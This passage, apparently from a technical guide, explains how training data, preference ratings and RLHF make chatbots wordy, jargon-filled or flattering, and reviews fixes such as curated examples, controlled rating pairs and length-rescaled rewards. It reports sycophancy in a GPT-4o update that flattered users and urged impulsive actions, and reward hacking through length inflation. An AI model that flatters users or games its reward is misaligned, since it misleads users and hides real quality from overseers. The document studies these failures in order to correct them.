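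Later training doesn't necessarily remove the teacher's style. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replaced each word in the models' answers with its part of speech, so that "a sorted copy" became article, adjective, noun. They counted sequences of three to five labels. They tested 12 public models built from models trained on answers by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Ten of the 12 had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any new R1 answers. The method still identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on four sets of prompts. In 13 public training histories, the resemblance appeared as soon as the student had trained on the teacher's answers and remained at every later checkpoint.

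However, further fine-tuning on demonstrations could hide the original teacher. A developer who wants to remove an inherited manner should therefore replace the examples, or add better ones, before relying on reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues measured grammatical patterns rather than faults, so their results don't show that padding or needless hedges are equally persistent.

A company can also pass a habit from one of its own models to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a fondness for goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, and OpenAI later found many examples with these words in its fine-tuning data. The company describes a loop in which the reward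 favours a phrase, the model writes it more often, and some of those answers become training examples that make the phrase more frequent still. OpenAI gives no figure for how much the reused examples contributed. The same loop could spread a coined term or a stock summary.

Student models also copy the length of their teacher's reasoning, which can make them perform worse. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on the same benchmark. The strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student. That student's reasoning was about as brief as its teacher's but not as good. When asked to answer as a grumpy neighbour who had installed doorbells before, the student used 155 tokens of reasoning, in which it covered the practical question but missed the personal side of the character.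 Brief reasoning can be enough for a strong model that needs few steps, but a weaker model can do worse by imitating it.

### Shorter answers through data curation

If student models copy the length of their examples, concise examples should produce concise models. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) tests this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. DatologyAI is a data-curation company, and the study evaluates the company's own process. The study changed the data used to teach a language model to use images, a stage that comes before demonstration fine-tuning. But most of that data is questions or instructions with answers, so the model still learns by imitation.

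The baseline was a public collection of about 10 million examples, whose compilers had used models to rewrite answers into longer, step-by-step ones. According to *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), the company's earlier paper on the same models, DatologyAI removed duplicates, rebalanced the mix of tasks, filtered out poor examples and added synthetic ones. It kept the model design, the training recipe and the total of 25 billion training tokens the same. On 20 benchmarks, the models trained on the curated data gave shorter and more accurate answers:

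| Model size (parameters) | Mean tokens per answer, baseline | Mean tokens, curated | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, curated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57.3 | 32.4 | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| 2 billion | 55.8 | 42.1 | 54.1% | 66.0% |
| 4 billion | 59.6 | 32.5 | 54.9% | 69.1% |

When the researchers compared answers of equal length, the curated models were still right about 17.6 percentage points more often, so the improvement in accuracy didn't come from short answers being easier to grade. But much of the gain came from tasks in which a model locates objects in an image. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the average gain on the 11 benchmarks used to guide the curation was 15.4 points, and it fell to 4.8 without the four location tests. Three of Alibaba's Qwen models, which write longer answers, were 4 to 7 points more accurate than the curated models at equal length.

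The image captions are the most relevant result for someone who wants better explanations. At 2 billion parameters, curation made captions 59% shorter and reduced mentions of things that weren't in the image by 19%, while the captions named slightly more of the objects they should have. This is good evidence that the baseline captions contained padding. But across all the benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter curated model's median answer was only three tokens long, so most of the test involved no explaining. DatologyAI also changed several things at once, so it's impossible to tell how much of the shortening came from cutting wordy examples.

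### Human or model writers

Human writers are slow and expensive, and text from the web has its own stylistic quirks. Zhou and colleagues selected Reddit posts by hand because witty or sarcastic comments often get more votes there than informative ones. Their 200 wikiHow answers averaged 1,811 tokens, compared with 334 for the answers they wrote themselves. The wikiHow answers were therefore a fifth of the examples but about half of the answer text. Since every token normally counts equally in training, a developer who balances sources by number of examples can still train a model mostly on the longest examples.

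A teacher model is cheaper and more consistent, but it may repeat the same habits across thousands of examples. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) counts such habits in 200 maths answers per teacher. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, averaging about seven per answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. A carefully customised prompt can suppress these habits when the teacher writes the examples.

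Another fix keeps the teacher's content but puts it in the student's style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), the teacher and student models take turns writing parts of each answer. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the parts that require skill. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, gives the teacher three samples of the student's writing and tells it to match their register, length and level of detail without changing its decisions. Both methods stop the student from picking up the teacher's habits, but neither helps if the student already writes badly.

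### One house style or many

A single house style makes a model predictable. In early trials, Zhou and colleagues found that a consistent format, with an acknowledgement before the answer, generally improved results. The risk is that the model uses the format everywhere, so that somebody who only wants a boiling point gets the same kind first sentence that a parent may welcome when asking how to help a lonely child.

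A stock opening can become more common in a model's answers than it was in the examples. Suppose 60% of the examples open with "Great question!" and the other 40% are split evenly among forty other openings, whatever the question. A model that imitates them perfectly gives "Great question!" a probability of 60%. If the chatbot always picks the most likely opening, every answer will start that way. Developers can instead have it choose at random, in proportion to probabilities adjusted by a setting called temperature. A temperature below 1 makes likely options even more likely. At 0.7, the value Zhou and colleagues used, about 90% of answers would open with the phrase. Closing summaries can spread to every answer in the same way.

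Adding more styles doesn't solve this if the developer assigns them at random, because the model can't learn when each one fits. The examples should vary with the question. The answer to a question about a date should be a date, and an answer should end with a summary only if it's long enough to need one. Developers can also write examples for particular kinds of reader.

### Filtering by length

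A length filter is easy to apply, but it can remove the best examples. Zhou and colleagues discarded Stack Exchange answers of fewer than 1,200 characters, which would have excluded the plain answer about database indexes, at about 400. A maximum of 100 words would reject the padded answer but keep the over-hedged and jargon-filled ones, and it would also exclude any explanation that needed 300 words. It is safer to have an editor cut what the intended reader doesn't need and keep the shortened answer, whatever its length. The model's answers may still grow longer again if later training rewards length.

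Before training, a developer can sort the examples by their first and last sentences to reveal stock phrases. Someone should read the examples that share a phrase before deleting them. When OpenAI searched its data for other overused creatures, it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The developer can then fine-tune two copies of a small model, one on the original examples and one on the edited set, and give readers both models' answers to the same new questions. If the model trained on the edited set gives shorter answers but readers understand them less well, the editor has cut too much.

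## Collecting preferences without teaching bad habits

A model trained on carefully edited examples can still pick up padding and jargon at the next stage, when people or other models choose between answers. Each choice should favour the better answer, but it also depends on what the judge had the time and knowledge to notice.

### How developers gather comparisons

Comparisons suit questions that no program can settle. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." One of its examples is judging which of two explanations is clearer.

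If two answers about database indexes both open with "Great question!", a rater's choice between them can't count against the greeting. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examines seven collections of paired answers and distinguishes the features that differ within pairs, which raters are able to judge, from the features that predict their choices. For each collection, a small neural network reduced the difference between two answers to about four features out of a possible 32, and a language model described those features in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length.

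The PRISM and Community Alignment collections both told raters to start conversations about their values. PRISM drew its answers from 21 models, so the answers raters compared differed in style, tone and whether the model answered at all. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, so the style stayed fairly constant while the content varied. A developer who wants raters to judge clarity therefore has to choose the answers as carefully as the instructions.

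Raters in most of the collections liked visible structure. On LMArena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. In Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points, although an estimated 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Preferences about tone differed between collections. Visitors to LMArena liked an informal tone, while PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Flippant jokes helped answers on Reddit but hurt them in HH-RLHF, an early collection from Anthropic.

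Developers often pool such collections, which gives the reward model contradictory training signals about tone. Pooling may also improve performance very little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares reward models trained on different public collections. One trained on all the popular collections together averaged 68.9 across a set of benchmarks, against 68.8 for one trained on UltraFeedback alone.

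### What a hurried rater notices

Anyone can see at a glance that an answer has headings, but checking whether it is right takes time. In 2023 Bloomberg reported on contractors without specific expertise who rated answers from Google's chatbot. Their deadlines could be as short as three minutes, according to the extract in OSnews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*. Google let them rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and its guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example concerned doses of a blood pressure drug, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

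Three minutes is very little time to compare two chatbot answers. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of preference pairs whose answers average 527 tokens, or roughly 400 words. At 230 milliseconds a word, a rater would need about three minutes just to read two such answers once. Google's hurried ratings may not have shaped its models, however. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, the company later told the Guardian that its quality raters help to measure its systems but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models".

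An early experiment showed that a confident tone can hide errors from raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models answer cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or technical language. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and missed more when the answer sounded authoritative. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones.

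Assertiveness correlated with the quality scores at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. Good answers may sound more assured, so these figures don't show that raters rewarded the tone itself. The evidence against complex language is weaker still. Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, and the researchers found that the complex answers did contain fewer errors. All five models are long out of date, but the experiment was mainly about human judgment, which has probably changed less.

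Presentation can also decide which response people prefer overall when the content is about equal. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants agreed with a human's and an AI system's comments on individual sentences about equally often. But when asked which set of comments they preferred as a whole, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% chose the human's. The study attributes this gap to style and structure.

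### Controlled pairs that isolate one feature

Ordinary comparisons can't show whether judges reward length for its own sake, because a longer answer may also be more complete. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs that were meant to differ in only one of five features:

- length
- structure, mainly list formatting
- jargon
- sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user too readily or flattering them
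- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites because any side effect of rewriting, such as smoother wording, should appear in both. In one example about the benefits of exercise, the jargon version replaced "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis".

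The study used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The questions for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and those for vagueness concerned research on language technology. Four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters scored every pair. All four had been trained on the Skywork collection that Liu and colleagues describe. Three general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also judged the pairs.

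The researchers collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority verdict. They recruited most of the judges in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a site for paid studies. Judges could declare a tie and had to give a reason for each choice. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

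The reward models departed further from human preferences on length than on structure. They scored the verbose version higher 60.1% of the time, while people chose it just 33.7% of the time. They scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only 12.6% of those pairs.

Jargon produced one of the widest gaps between people and reward models. People chose the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 47.5%, so the models showed little of the human preference against jargon. They disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Independent choices at those rates would disagree about 49% of the time, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting when people would accept technical language. Disagreement also exceeded 50%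 for vagueness and averaged 39.4% across the five features.

The general-purpose models were especially biased toward flattery, choosing the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with one of these models to save money could therefore end up with a more flattering chatbot.

The researchers also measured how much more of a feature one answer had than the other, and correlated that difference with which answer was chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. On average, people slightly avoided the features that the reward models moderately favoured, although they did like structure.

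The human verdicts are less solid than a majority vote suggests. The study's agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a majority, and on 29 of 91 for jargon. When the raters split, one different rater could have reversed the result, so a reward model's failure to match it is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. The vagueness pairs had the highest agreement, but their judges were researchers who knew what they were testing. The rewriting also didn't always isolate one feature. For example, the sample long answer about exercise recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, which the short one doesn't. These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one for jargon.

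### Why the training data favoured jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from Skywork, a dataset used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time, but people in the controlled experiment rejected jargon by a wide margin.

One likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers comes with other qualities. The largest part of Skywork is a group of collections called Magpie, in which about half the pairs concern maths and another 14% concern code. The correct answer to a technical question often needs technical terms, so a judge who chooses it because it is correct is also counted as preferring jargon. In the controlled pairs, the jargon doesn't make an answer more correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a feature also makes it more noticeable.

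A second explanation is that people made few of the choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the preferred answers in Skywork as chosen by humans, but the breakdown by Liu and colleagues gives a different picture:

| Source of the preference | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, an earlier reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People rating general quality | 7,221 | 9% |
| People labelling harmful requests and refusals | 6,709 | 8% |

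The 54.4% therefore mostly reflects the preferences of other models and is poor evidence that human raters reward jargon. The reward models in the experiment used a later version of Skywork, but *RM-R1* (2025) lists the same numbers for both human-labelled parts. *RM-R1* also reports that in one Magpie subset, about 30% of the collection, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker and no accepted answer did. A reward model could predict those choices perfectly from the marker alone.

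A preference of 54.4% is small. By the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives the jargon answer a lead of 0.18, compared with 0.8 in the earlier example of the plain and padded answers. However, reinforcement learning can enlarge even a slight bias.

### Repairing a reward model with flipped examples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, kept the preferred answer, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected one to include the feature, such as jargon. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature and trained the reward models further on them. For jargon and structure, they mixed in 250 ordinary examples to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

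Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The results varied by feature, as the changes in percentage points show:

| Feature | How often the reward models chose the altered answer | 95% interval | Disagreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
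| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | −22.8 to +6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | −20.2 to +0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

The repair clearly helped with vagueness and jargon. For length, the reward models chose the longer answer less often, but there is no good evidence that they got better at matching people's judgments about which long answers to reject. Training against structure may have slightly hurt, because the reward models already favored structure about as much as people did. A developer should therefore measure human preferences first and correct only the features that a reward model overvalues.

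Combining the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness also worked. The reward models chose jargon just over 23% of the time, down from 47.5% and close to the human rate of 20.9%. They chose longer answers 45.2% of the time, down from 60.1%. Their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, dropped by only about 0.9%. But the study didn't train a chatbot with the repaired reward models, so it doesn't show that the resulting prose would be easier to read.

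The new pairs also don't specify who the reader is, so a model trained on them learns to avoid jargon whether the question comes from a beginner or a database engineer. A developer could describe the reader in the prompt and include pairs in which the technical answer is preferred, so that training doesn't penalise terms an engineer needs.

### Human feedback and overused words

Preferences can also affect which words a model uses. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "underscore" as a verb about 125 times per million words, compared with four for the base version, and "nuanced" 51 times, compared with 0.6. The base model produced 2.3 million words, so 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences, which makes the study's percentage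 increases for the rarest words unreliable. But nearly all the words that the tuned model used significantly more than the base model were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the tuned version had also learned from demonstrations, which alone can teach a model to overuse certain words. Juzek and Ward therefore tested directly whether people prefer the overused words. They generated hundreds of abstracts from the same notes and paired versions containing many of these words with versions of similar length containing few. They left out "delve" and 20 other notorious words because participants might have recognised them. They drew 90% of their 400 participants from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because companies often recruit raters in the global South.

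Across 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant but very slight preference. An individual rater probably wouldn't notice it, and a developer who read a few dozen comparisons would miss it too. The paired abstracts may also have differed in other ways, such as sentence structure, so the words might not account for the whole effect.

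Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. Inattention was common in their own study, where they excluded 158 of the 400 participants for failing questions that told them which button to click. But the study didn't test the skimming theory, and the raters' age or variety of English might matter instead. Participants also seemed to be tired of the word "nuanced". When the version with more overused words contained it, they chose that version only 46.6% of the time, against 54.5% for the other pairs.

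### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

Chatbot users also supply preferences when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These ratings contributed to a failure of tone in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for why an update made its chatbot more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User ratings can favour agreeable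 answers, and OpenAI thinks they probably amplified the shift.

In the controlled pairs, paid raters read praise for somebody else's opinion, and they chose the flattering answer about half the time. A ChatGPT user reads praise for their own idea and may find it harder to mark down. The user also rates the answer before finding out whether the advice was any good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

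Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' verdict, and later called this the wrong decision. Adding more users to the trial would not have helped much if they also liked being agreed with.

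The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. The account is first-hand, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. It supports the view that user ratings contributed to the flattery but doesn't show that they would have caused it alone.

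### Instructions for raters

Many instructions leave raters to decide what "better" means. Juzek and Ward asked participants which version they preferred overall. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked theirs to pay close attention to content and formatting, and to justify each choice in detail. Neither told the raters who the answer was for, although nobody can judge jargon without knowing that. For the question about database indexes, a developer could write:

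> Choose the answer that would better help a programmer who has never studied databases explain why an index speeds up a search. Mark any term this reader wouldn't know. Don't reward or penalise length by itself, but mark any sentence this reader doesn't need.

Marking words and sentences takes longer than clicking a button, but it gives the developer evidence about why an answer won, as do written reasons. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of raters' explanations matched at least one of the four features that Movva and colleagues' method had identified in the pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for four random features. The developer should allow time for the extra work and pay by the hour, so that raters don't lose money by reading carefully.

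A few test pairs can show whether the instructions work. One could pair an answer with a padded copy of itself, and another could include an answer that confidently states a factual error. If many raters choose the padded copy, the developer should revise the instructions before collecting thousands of judgments. If only one does, that rater may need more training.

### Expert and lay raters

Experts can better judge whether an answer is correct, and they can also help with tone. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares crowdworkers' ratings of supportive messages with those of experts. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, ranged from 0.1 to 0.63 with a median of 0.33, and the crowdworkers were consistently more generous. The study suggests that crowdworkers responded more to a message's kind intentions than to what it said.

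Experts can be poor judges of clarity. A database engineer, for example, may not notice that "selectivity" needs explaining. A beginner will notice, but may also be satisfied by a smooth explanation that is wrong. It makes sense to have an engineer check the facts first, and then ask beginners to choose among the correct answers. The developer can also test the beginners' comprehension with a short question.

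Hiring qualified people doesn't guarantee human judgments. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* reported that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were checking for people who used AI to do their reviewing, and that some had lost their jobs for it. A contractor who has a chatbot make the comparison submits the chatbot's preferences as human ones, possibly including a bias toward flattery. Google has used "super raters" with master's degrees or doctorates, and according to a Wired report quoted by Slashdot, its contractor GlobalLogic appeared to be using human ratings to train an automatic system to replace the raters. If so, the system could learn any bias the raters shared and continue to apply it after they left.

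### Separate scores for clarity and correctness

A single overall choice can hide a trade-off between clarity and correctness. When Hosking and colleagues related overall scores to specific errors, they found that refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Separate scores make such a trade-off visible, but only if the developer keeps them separate in training. In the part of the Skywork dataset where people rated general quality, answers have scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Liu and colleagues used only the helpfulness score to pick the preferred answer in each pair, so the reward model was not trained directly on the other four.

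Adding the scores can also go wrong. Suppose a clear but mistaken answer gets 2 out of 5 for correctness and 5 for clarity, while a correct answer full of jargon gets 5 and 1. The mistaken answer wins 7 to 6. A safer rule is to discard any answer that scores below 4 for correctness, then compare the rest on clarity. If only the jargon answer is left, the developer needs another correct answer to compare it with.

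Ideally, different people should give the two scores, because a rater who dislikes an answer for one reason tends to mark it down for others. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. These answers deserved low marks for relevance, but the crowdworkers also judged them to be less factual and more self-contradictory, qualities that the mismatch didn't affect.

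### Checking the data before training

After collecting judgments, a developer can check them for unintended preferences. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that groups answers by topic and ranks the features that raters favour or penalise within each group. It splits the data in half and keeps only effects that have the same direction in both halves. Grouping by topic matters for jargon because a preference for technical terms might be sensible in answers about chip design but harmful in answers about first aid.

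The same kind of check works on a reward. When OpenAI investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often, it compared answers to the same task with and without the creatures. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. A developer could run this comparison for any suspected habit, such as using the word "underscore" or adding closing summaries.

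If the choices themselves are wrong, the developer can reverse them. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena's visitors often preferred a harmful answer to a refusal. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 clearest cases, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other scores hardly changed. But reversing every choice that favoured jargon would be a mistake, because some of those answers were preferred for being correct. An editor could instead rewrite the preferred answer in plainer words and ask the intended readers to compare the two versions.

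## Keeping answers from growing longer under reward

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it said the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as reminding people that OpenAI had trained it. The company attributed these faults to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive, and to over-optimisation, which means training a model to keep raising its reward score after higher scores have stopped meaning better answers. Over-optimisation explains how a preference too slight for most raters to notice can end up in nearly every answer.

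### How a slight bias becomes a habit

For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model writes answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the score. RLHF tries to maximise the score minus the KL penalty, averaged over the trained model's answers:

r(y) − β × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

To find the best possible p, define another set of probabilities:

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

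Z is whatever number makes these probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β × log(q(y)/p₀(y)) + β × log Z. Putting that into the first formula turns the average into

β × log Z − β × (KL distance from p to q)

The model can't change Z, and a KL distance is never below zero. The average is therefore highest when the distance is zero, which happens only when p equals q. In other words, the ideal trained model gives each answer its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to add up to 1. When comparing two answers, Z cancels:

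new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The 54.4% preference for jargon in the Skywork data corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.18. If β is 0.05, dividing the unrounded gap by β gives 3.53, and exp(3.53) is about 34. If the starting model uses jargon in 20% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 34 gives about 8.5 to 1, so the trained model would use jargon in about 89% of its answers.

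This is only an illustration. It assumes that the reward model learned exactly this gap, that the answers are otherwise equally good, and that training reaches the ideal. Real training usually stops earlier, and some algorithms standardise the rewards first, which changes the effect of β. The share of answers with jargon also depends heavily on β, and would be 23% with β at 1, 38% at 0.2 and 99.9% at 0.02. Larger differences in reward have a disproportionately larger effect, so a slight bias matters most when the answers are otherwise about equally good.

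Answer length has no natural maximum, so it can keep growing. Say the starting model's answers to a prompt average 200 tokens, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 60, and the reward model adds 0.1 for every extra 100 tokens. With β, the weight on the KL penalty, at 0.05, the formula raises the average by 0.001 × 60² / 0.05, or 72 tokens. If the developer then starts a second round from the trained model, the KL penalty no longer applies to those 72 tokens, and the second round can add 72 more.

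The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains wordiness similarly. A single score leaves out much of what makes an answer good, and training amplifies the surface features that still raise the score. Very little biased data may be enough to start this process, since *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% of the data can cause a significant format bias.

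### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's benefit came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgments of long answers to general questions, the Stack Exchange set ranks technical answers by upvotes, and RLCD has conversations in which a model wrote both the good and the bad replies.

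| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Mean tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

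For the fourth row, the researchers grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, almost all the improvement came from answers moving into longer bands. The Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

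The targets were 156, 250 and 120 tokens. This formula produced about the same win rates as a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences.

The judges were OpenAI models, which may also have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from length-only training. Without the KL penalty, length-only training did little better, at 53% and 51%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to fill the extra space with description.

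The reward models rewarded length more strongly than the preference data did. On WebGPT, the longer answer won only 55.7% of pairs, but the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. The reward model had low confidence on most pairs. Where its confidence was high, it usually scored the longer answer higher, even when that was wrong. Length is easy to detect, so a reward model can learn it before subtler features.

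Longer answers often contain more information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 compare altered answers with its own ordinary ones. Repeating an answer three times made it lose more often than it won, and so did adding broad, unrelated details. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised the win rate from 50% to 70.16%. Information evidently mattered more to the result than length itself, although some of it may have been information that a reader didn't need. Removing the effect of length on a reward model's scores could therefore also remove its preference for complete answers.

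### Changing the reward

Singhal and colleagues tried several fixes, and none worked on all three datasets. Tripling β to 0.12 cut the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the judges preferred the ordinary model's answers 55% of the time. A length penalty made training fail on two of the datasets. Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked well on Stack Exchange, where answers fell to 148 tokens and the judges preferred them to the ordinary model's 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing.

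Newer repairs change the score itself or how the reward model calculates it:

| Repair | Score used in training | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | r − λ × length | May favour short, useless or overconfident answers |
| Length-corrected reward model | r, recalculated without the signal for length | May remove useful information and leaves other biases in place |
| Rescaling | r / (1 + α × length / group average) | If α is too large, answers get shorter but improve little |

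In the table, λ and α are numbers the developer chooses to set the strength of the repair. The group average comes from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, proposed the rescaling formula, which they call GR³. They argue that a penalty gives the model a way to earn reward by being brief, whether or not the answer is any good. With rescaling, a poor answer gains almost nothing from brevity because its reward is already small. Here are invented rewards for the plain and padded answers about database indexes and for a three-word reply:

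| Answer | Words | Original reward | Minus 0.8 per 100 words | Rescaled, α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Because it's sorted." | 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Plain | 82 | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.45 |
| Padded | 168 | 0.65 | −0.69 | 0.39 |

The original reward slightly favours the padded answer. The penalty ranks the useless reply first, while rescaling ranks the plain answer first. A weaker penalty, between about 0.06 and 0.70 per 100 words, would also rank the plain answer first. But the range that works differs between prompts, and every penalty strength Li and colleagues tried made the model cut length quickly and perform worse. Some developers apply the penalty only to correct answers, which requires a pass-or-fail reward. Rescaling also works with a reward model's graded scores, but the scores must be positive, because shrinking a negative score towards zero would reward length. Li and colleagues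 used a sigmoid to put the scores between 0 and 1.

They trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning turned off, on prompts from LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena or just Arena. They then tested them on two chat benchmarks:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
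| Qwen3-8B | Rescaled | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | Rescaled | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |

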